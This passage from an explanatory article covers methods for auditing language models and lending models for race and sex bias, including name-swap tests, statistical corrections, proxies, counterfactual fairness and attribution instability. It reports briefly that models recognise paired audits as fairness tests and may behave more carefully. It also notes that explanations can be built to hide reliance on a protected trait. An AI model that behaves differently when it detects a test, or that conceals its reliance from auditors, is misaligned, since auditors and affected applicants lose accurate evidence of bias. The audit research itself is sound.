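GPT-4o-mini's apparent preference for men in the combined comparison came from the descriptions. The male name had no significant effect, and its estimated effect was slightly unfavourable to men. The name did affect the other three models, but it accounted for only a third to three-fifths of the gap.

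Models may also fail to recognise the group the researchers intended. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group from the full profile, the models almost always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. They identified the White versions only 8% of the time, and otherwise usually answered that they could not tell. A comparison labelled "Black and White" may therefore compare profiles that have a clear sign of race with profiles that don't.

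### The wording and realism of the task

Changing the instructions can change the size of the gap. Keita and colleagues asked for salary estimates "based on the name only" and "based on the entire profile", but supplied the full résumé both times. The gap between men and women was larger with the first instruction in eight of the ten combinations. For Mistral as an ordinary recruiter, it was 4.3% with the first instruction and 2.1% with the second. A larger gap is expected when the instruction is to use only the name, but a real employer would be unlikely to give that instruction.

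In a study of mistakes in audits, Vohra and Ravikiran tested paraphrases that kept the meaning the same. One of them at first seemed to create a large bias, with applicants with Black names scoring 0.32 points lower than those with White names on a five-point scale. But the schedule had accidentally given the Black names weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points. A paired test can therefore mislead if the applications are poorly matched.

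The information in the prompt can also hide or reveal bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Copying would have hidden any bias in those models' ratings, so the researchers removed the patient's rating from the main study. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which added detail revealed bias. Instructions to avoid bias worked on simple hiring prompts but failed once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

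### Models that recognise a test

Four applications that differ only in the name look like a test, and a model that detects this may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models earlier requests and asked what the purpose had been. When the applications differed only in names that signalled different races, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time. When answering in their own words, they described 89% of these requests this way.

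The models also ranked all four candidates equally every time. Identical applications deserve equal ranks, and the models gave the same ties when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties are therefore not evidence of a hidden preference, and they don't show how the models would treat candidates in a less obvious comparison.

To disguise the test, the researchers mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across many requests. On a multiple-choice question, models still chose the fairness option for 70% of the disguised requests, but they also chose it for 74% of similar requests that contained no racial comparison. Without a list of options, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2% of the disguised requests. The multiple-choice question therefore mostly measured the models' willingness to pick the answer it suggested. The disguise probably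 worked, although a model might notice a test without mentioning it.

### Significance and the number of comparisons

An audit that compares many groups, models and tasks will find some differences by chance. If a researcher ran 36 independent tests on a model with no bias, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models for racial bias, which gives a threshold of 0.05/14, or 0.0036. At that threshold, two of the nine results in favour of Black names, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.041, are no longer significant.

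A researcher who corrects for multiple comparisons has to decide which tests to group together. When Young and Matthews grouped the seven comparisons for each model, task and outcome, six differences were significant, and all six showed higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. When they grouped all 1,386 comparisons together, none was significant. Both corrections are legitimate, but the first suits a hospital checking one particular model, while the second suits a claim about language models in general.

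A correction for multiple comparisons can also make it impossible to find a significant result. For the six cases they wrote themselves, Young and Matthews tested whether the differences between patients tended to have the same sign. Six signs can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, so even if all six differences had the same sign, the p-value could not fall below 2/64, or 0.031. With seven comparisons to correct for, at least one p-value had to be below about 0.007 for any result to be significant, so no result on these cases could have been.

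An audit that finds no bias should show how large a bias it could have missed. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their rankings of emergency patients to see whether the analysis would detect them. It recovered 0.48 of an added 0.50 positions, but could not distinguish differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. After collecting more data on hiring, they could rule out an average penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black names in the rankings. They did not collect more data on loans or emergency patients, where differences of up to 0.13 and 0.23 positions, respectively, could easily have gone undetected.

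## Why can an unfair model show no sensitivity to race or sex?

Suppose a lender's model takes only an applicant's postcode as input. It approves everyone who lives in area A and refuses everyone else. Area A is home to 80% of applicants from one racial group but only 20% from another. A paired test that switches an applicant's race shows no change in the decision, because race is not an input. Yet the model approves 80% of the first group and 20% of the second.

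Postcode acts here as a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. Of the approved applicants, 80% belong to the first group. Sensitivity analysis shows that the model depends on postcode, since moving an applicant into or out of area A reverses the decision, but it can't show who lives there. To find the disparity, an auditor has to know the applicants' race and compare approval rates.

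### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

In US law, disparate treatment is the direct use of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact is unequal outcomes from a neutral rule. The four-fifths rule, a rough test for disparate impact in US employment law, flags a practice if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The lender's ratio is 20/80, or 25%.

People who object only to unequal treatment can point out that the lender gives neighbours of different races the same answer, and that it didn't decide where anyone lives. They can also object to the remedy. If the model approves a share a of applicants in area A and a share b elsewhere, the two groups' approval rates are

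0.8a + 0.2b and 0.2a + 0.8b

The rates are equal only if a = b, so the lender can equalise them only by ignoring postcode or by treating neighbours differently according to race.

People who object to unequal outcomes reply that past discrimination helped determine where people live, and that the lender's rule prolongs the effects of that discrimination. A ban only on the direct use of group membership is also easy to evade, because a lender that wants to exclude the second group can use postcode instead.

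A common compromise allows a disparity that serves a legitimate purpose. For example, the lender might show that people in area A are more likely to repay. But a feature can predict the recorded outcome for a bad reason. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, so a resident's address predicts arrest even if people everywhere break the law equally often.

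### Changing race and its consequences

Kusner and colleagues go beyond a paired test by asking what a person's other features would have been if that person had belonged to another group. Their criterion, counterfactual fairness, requires that for every person with features x and race a, and every other race a′,

P(output = y, had race been a | x, a) = P(output = y, had race been a′ | x, a)

Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps:

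1. Use the person's data to infer background factors that race did not cause.
2. Change race to a′.
3. Work out the other features from the new race and the same background factors, and run the model on them.

For the postcode example, suppose each person has an unobserved number u, spread evenly between 0 and 100. Members of the first group live in area A if u is at most 80, and members of the second if u is at most 20. A refused member of the second group has a u above 20. With the same u, that person would have lived in area A and been approved as a member of the first group if u was at most 80, which has a probability of 60/80, or 75%. The model is far from counterfactually fair, although it passes the paired test.

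The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a car insurer knows whether drivers prefer red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer them and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer them, but have no more accidents than anyone else. Let u be a driver's aggressiveness, a the group (0 or 1), and x = a + u the preference for red cars. The table shows the risk scores that two possible models give a driver with a = 0 and u = 2.

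| Model | Original score | Change race only | Change race and its effect on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| x − a | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first model never uses race, but it charges members of one group more for the same driving. The second model uses race to remove the irrelevant part of the colour preference, which leaves exactly u. This model is counterfactually fair, although it fails a paired test. A law against any direct use of race would forbid the second model, even though it is the fairer of the two.

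#### The assumptions behind the answer

Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of which features race affects and how. Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption. At the weakest level, the predictor uses only features that race does not affect, but there may be few or none. The next level adds unobserved background factors with assumed probability distributions. The strongest specifies exact equations, which let the analyst calculate the background factors from the data.

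No data can fully confirm such equations. Suppose that members of the first group live in area A if u is above 20, instead of at most 80. The share living there is still 80%, but now every refused member of the second group would have been approved in the first, rather than 75% of them. Even an ideal experiment could not distinguish the two versions, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. This model is unfair under both versions, but in a closer case, whether a model counts as fair could depend on the choice of equations.

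Kusner and colleagues tried the method on survey data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected both features, which ruled out the weakest level. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all the features and 0.894 without race and sex. It rose to 0.929 for a model based on an unobserved "knowledge" factor, and to 0.918 for one that removed the part of each score that race and sex predicted. If the assumed causal models were right, these last two models were fair and only slightly less accurate.

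If discrimination by employers makes members of one group more likely to default, counterfactual fairness forbids a lender to use that part of the risk, even if the lender can predict it accurately. Supporters see this as refusing to punish people twice for the same discrimination, but a lender may object that it should not have to bear the cost of other people's discrimination.

### Can race be treated as a cause?

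Some critics doubt that the counterfactual question makes sense. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to competitive ones.

A causal diagram of this case has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. Drawing separate arrows assumes that either link could change without the other, which treats sex as a trait that exists before its social effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. In the postcode example, one could similarly argue that living in a segregated area is part of what belonging to the second group means in that society.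 Changing a person's race while holding its social meaning fixed would then be incoherent.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, also raise the problem of vagueness. To judge whether Nora would have got a loan "if she had not been Latina", we have to decide which other facts about her stay the same, and different choices can give contradictory answers. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask researchers to state these choices openly.

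Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, an experimenter can change how an employer perceives an applicant's race by changing the name on the application.

The reply works well for names but less well for a whole life, where the analyst still has to choose which changes the shorthand includes. A paired test largely avoids this problem because it changes a record instead of a person, but that is also why it doesn't detect the postcode lender's unfairness.

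### Separating the paths

A more limited approach is to identify which features carry the influence of race or sex. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) does this for language models that score job applicants. Real résumé datasets usually leave out race and sex for privacy reasons, and audits that swap names can break the natural links between sex, education and experience. Yu and colleagues therefore used US population statistics to generate 60,884 résumés with realistic links between the features, covering five occupations.

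They split the effect of a protected characteristic on the score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The qualifications are education and years of experience, and the proxies are the applicant's name and state. The size of each indirect part can depend on whether the qualifications or the proxies change first, so Yu and colleagues average over both orders, as in Shapley values.

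They studied 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected characteristic. In 80 of these, the résumé had no photograph and did not state the applicant's race or sex. The patterns in the table can overlap.

| Pattern | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Direct effect with no photograph or stated race or sex | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
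| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

An audit that compares only average scores can miss effects that cancel out. If a model directly adds 2 points for men, but men lose an average of 2 points through their qualifications and names, men and women have the same average score even though the model favours a man over an equally qualified woman.

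The 49 direct effects are harder to interpret. A model given only the résumé can respond to sex only through something in the résumé. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred sex from details such as names and education, but by their own definitions, effects through those details belong to the other two paths. They also merged the values of some variables into broader groups to make the estimates more reliable. The influence of any detail lost in merging, such as the difference between two first names in the same group, could be counted as a direct effect.

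Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias of known size. They also acknowledge that deciding which inputs are qualifications and which are proxies is a legal and social judgement. They treat education as a legitimate qualification, but someone who blames unequal schooling on discrimination might disagree.

### Can attributions find a proxy?

Whether a feature is a proxy depends on the population as well as the model, which makes proxies difficult for attribution methods such as Shapley values to handle. Suppose the postcode model approves a member of the first group, and an analyst explains the decision with race included as a second feature, although the model ignores it. The model's average output is 0.5. Shapley values computed with marginal replacement, which ignores correlations between features, attribute 0.5 to postcode and 0 to race.

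With conditional replacement, knowing the applicant's race raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8. Knowing the postcode raises it to 1, after which race adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives race a score of (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15 and postcode a score of (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. Unlike the first method's scores, these reflect the link between postcode and race, but they do not show on their own whether the model uses race directly. An analyst can first query the model to find which features it uses, and then check how well those features, alone and together, predict race.

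#### Correlated features and retrained models

Correlation causes another problem when a lender retrains its model. Suppose the lender's records contain both postcode and average neighbourhood income, which are strongly correlated. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on postcode, while another run with a different random seed may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on neighbourhood income.

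*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of features can then have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a feature has a larger attribution than another in a model, it ranks higher for that model.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

(These meanings of "stable" and "complete" differ from the usual ones for attributions, which concern small changes to the input and scores that add up.)

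The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say postcode. If it is stable, it also puts postcode first for the second model. But that model relies more on neighbourhood income, so a faithful ranking must put income first. Putting income first leads to the same contradiction for the first model.

Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which is about what attributions reveal about one model's behaviour, this theorem is about whether a single ranking of features can describe several models. It depends mainly on the premise that training can produce models with opposite rankings. Correlation between features isn't enough to guarantee such models, because the features must also be about equally useful. In data from the lending company Lending Club, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but none of the pairs changed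 order.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features.

They describe 68% as a conservative figure because 20 models can miss a borderline pair. If each model has a 10% chance of giving the minority order, the survey detects the pair only 32% of the time. But a pair can also be counted wrongly. One with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and a single such pair makes the dataset count as unstable. Datasets with many features have many pairs, so the true figure could be below 68%.

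#### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is to train many models, usually at least 25, and average each feature's attributions. Features that matter equally on average then tie, so the ranking is more stable but no longer orders every pair of features. In simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%.

It can take many more models when two features are almost interchangeable. To keep reversals to about 5%, the number of models must be at least

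2.71 · (σ / Δ)²

where Δ is the average difference between the two features' attributions and σ is how much that difference varies between models. For two measurements of tumour cells with a correlation of 0.98, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which requires about 120 models. With 25, the order still changed 30% of the time. The researchers report no changes with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, and averaging all of them can produce only one ranking.

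The theorem does not limit direct queries of one fixed model. If the lender has deployed the model that relies on postcode, changing the postcode and running the model again will reveal that reliance every time. *The Attribution Impossibility* calls a SHAP audit for proxies a coin flip when the features are collinear and similarly important. This comparison is fair if the audit is meant to describe whatever model the lender might train next. But two auditors who retrain the model and disagree may each be right about their own version. An averaged ranking may also be wrong about the model in use, which could rely heavily on one of two features that the ranking treats as tied.

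Developers can also build models whose explanations conceal reliance on a protected characteristic, so reassuring attributions are not proof that a model ignores it.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. *The Attribution Impossibility* simulates this with 10,000 loan applications, 25 retrained models and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would get a different main reason depending on which model the lender used.

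Averaging the attributions over all 25 models gave every applicant a stable reason. But applicants need the reason for the lender's actual decision, and the average may name a feature that the deployed model barely uses. It seems better to explain the deployed model and use the retrained ones to check how arbitrary that explanation is. If salary and bonus swap ranks across the retrained models, the lender could investigate whether both contributed to the refusal before naming only one.

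An accurate reason can also hide a disparity. The postcode lender could truthfully write to every refused applicant that their address was the reason, and none of them could learn from their own letter that the approval rates were 80% and 20%.

US regulators have recently stopped treating such rates as evidence of a violation. The regulation that implements the Act had included an "effects test" since 1977. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that this test covered neutral practices that caused disproportionate harm. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed the test, effective July 21, 2026, and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also ended its enforcement against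 disparate impact.

These agencies would therefore probably not act against the postcode lender unless they found evidence that it chose postcode to exclude the second group. That evidence is more likely to be in the lender's emails than in its model. The official summary of the rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), does not list the duty to give reasons among the provisions the rule changes.

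The law may change again. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the agency's interpretation. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed the second lawsuit challenging the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them.

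In the European Union, the AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Article 13 will require providers of these systems to tell the organisations that use them about known or foreseeable circumstances that could put fundamental rights at risk. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules for these uses until December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

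*The Attribution Impossibility* argues that unstable rankings are a circumstance that providers must disclose. This reading is reasonable, but it is the researchers' own, not a regulator's. Disclosing unstable rankings would not expose the postcode lender, because its model has only one feature and so its ranking never changes.
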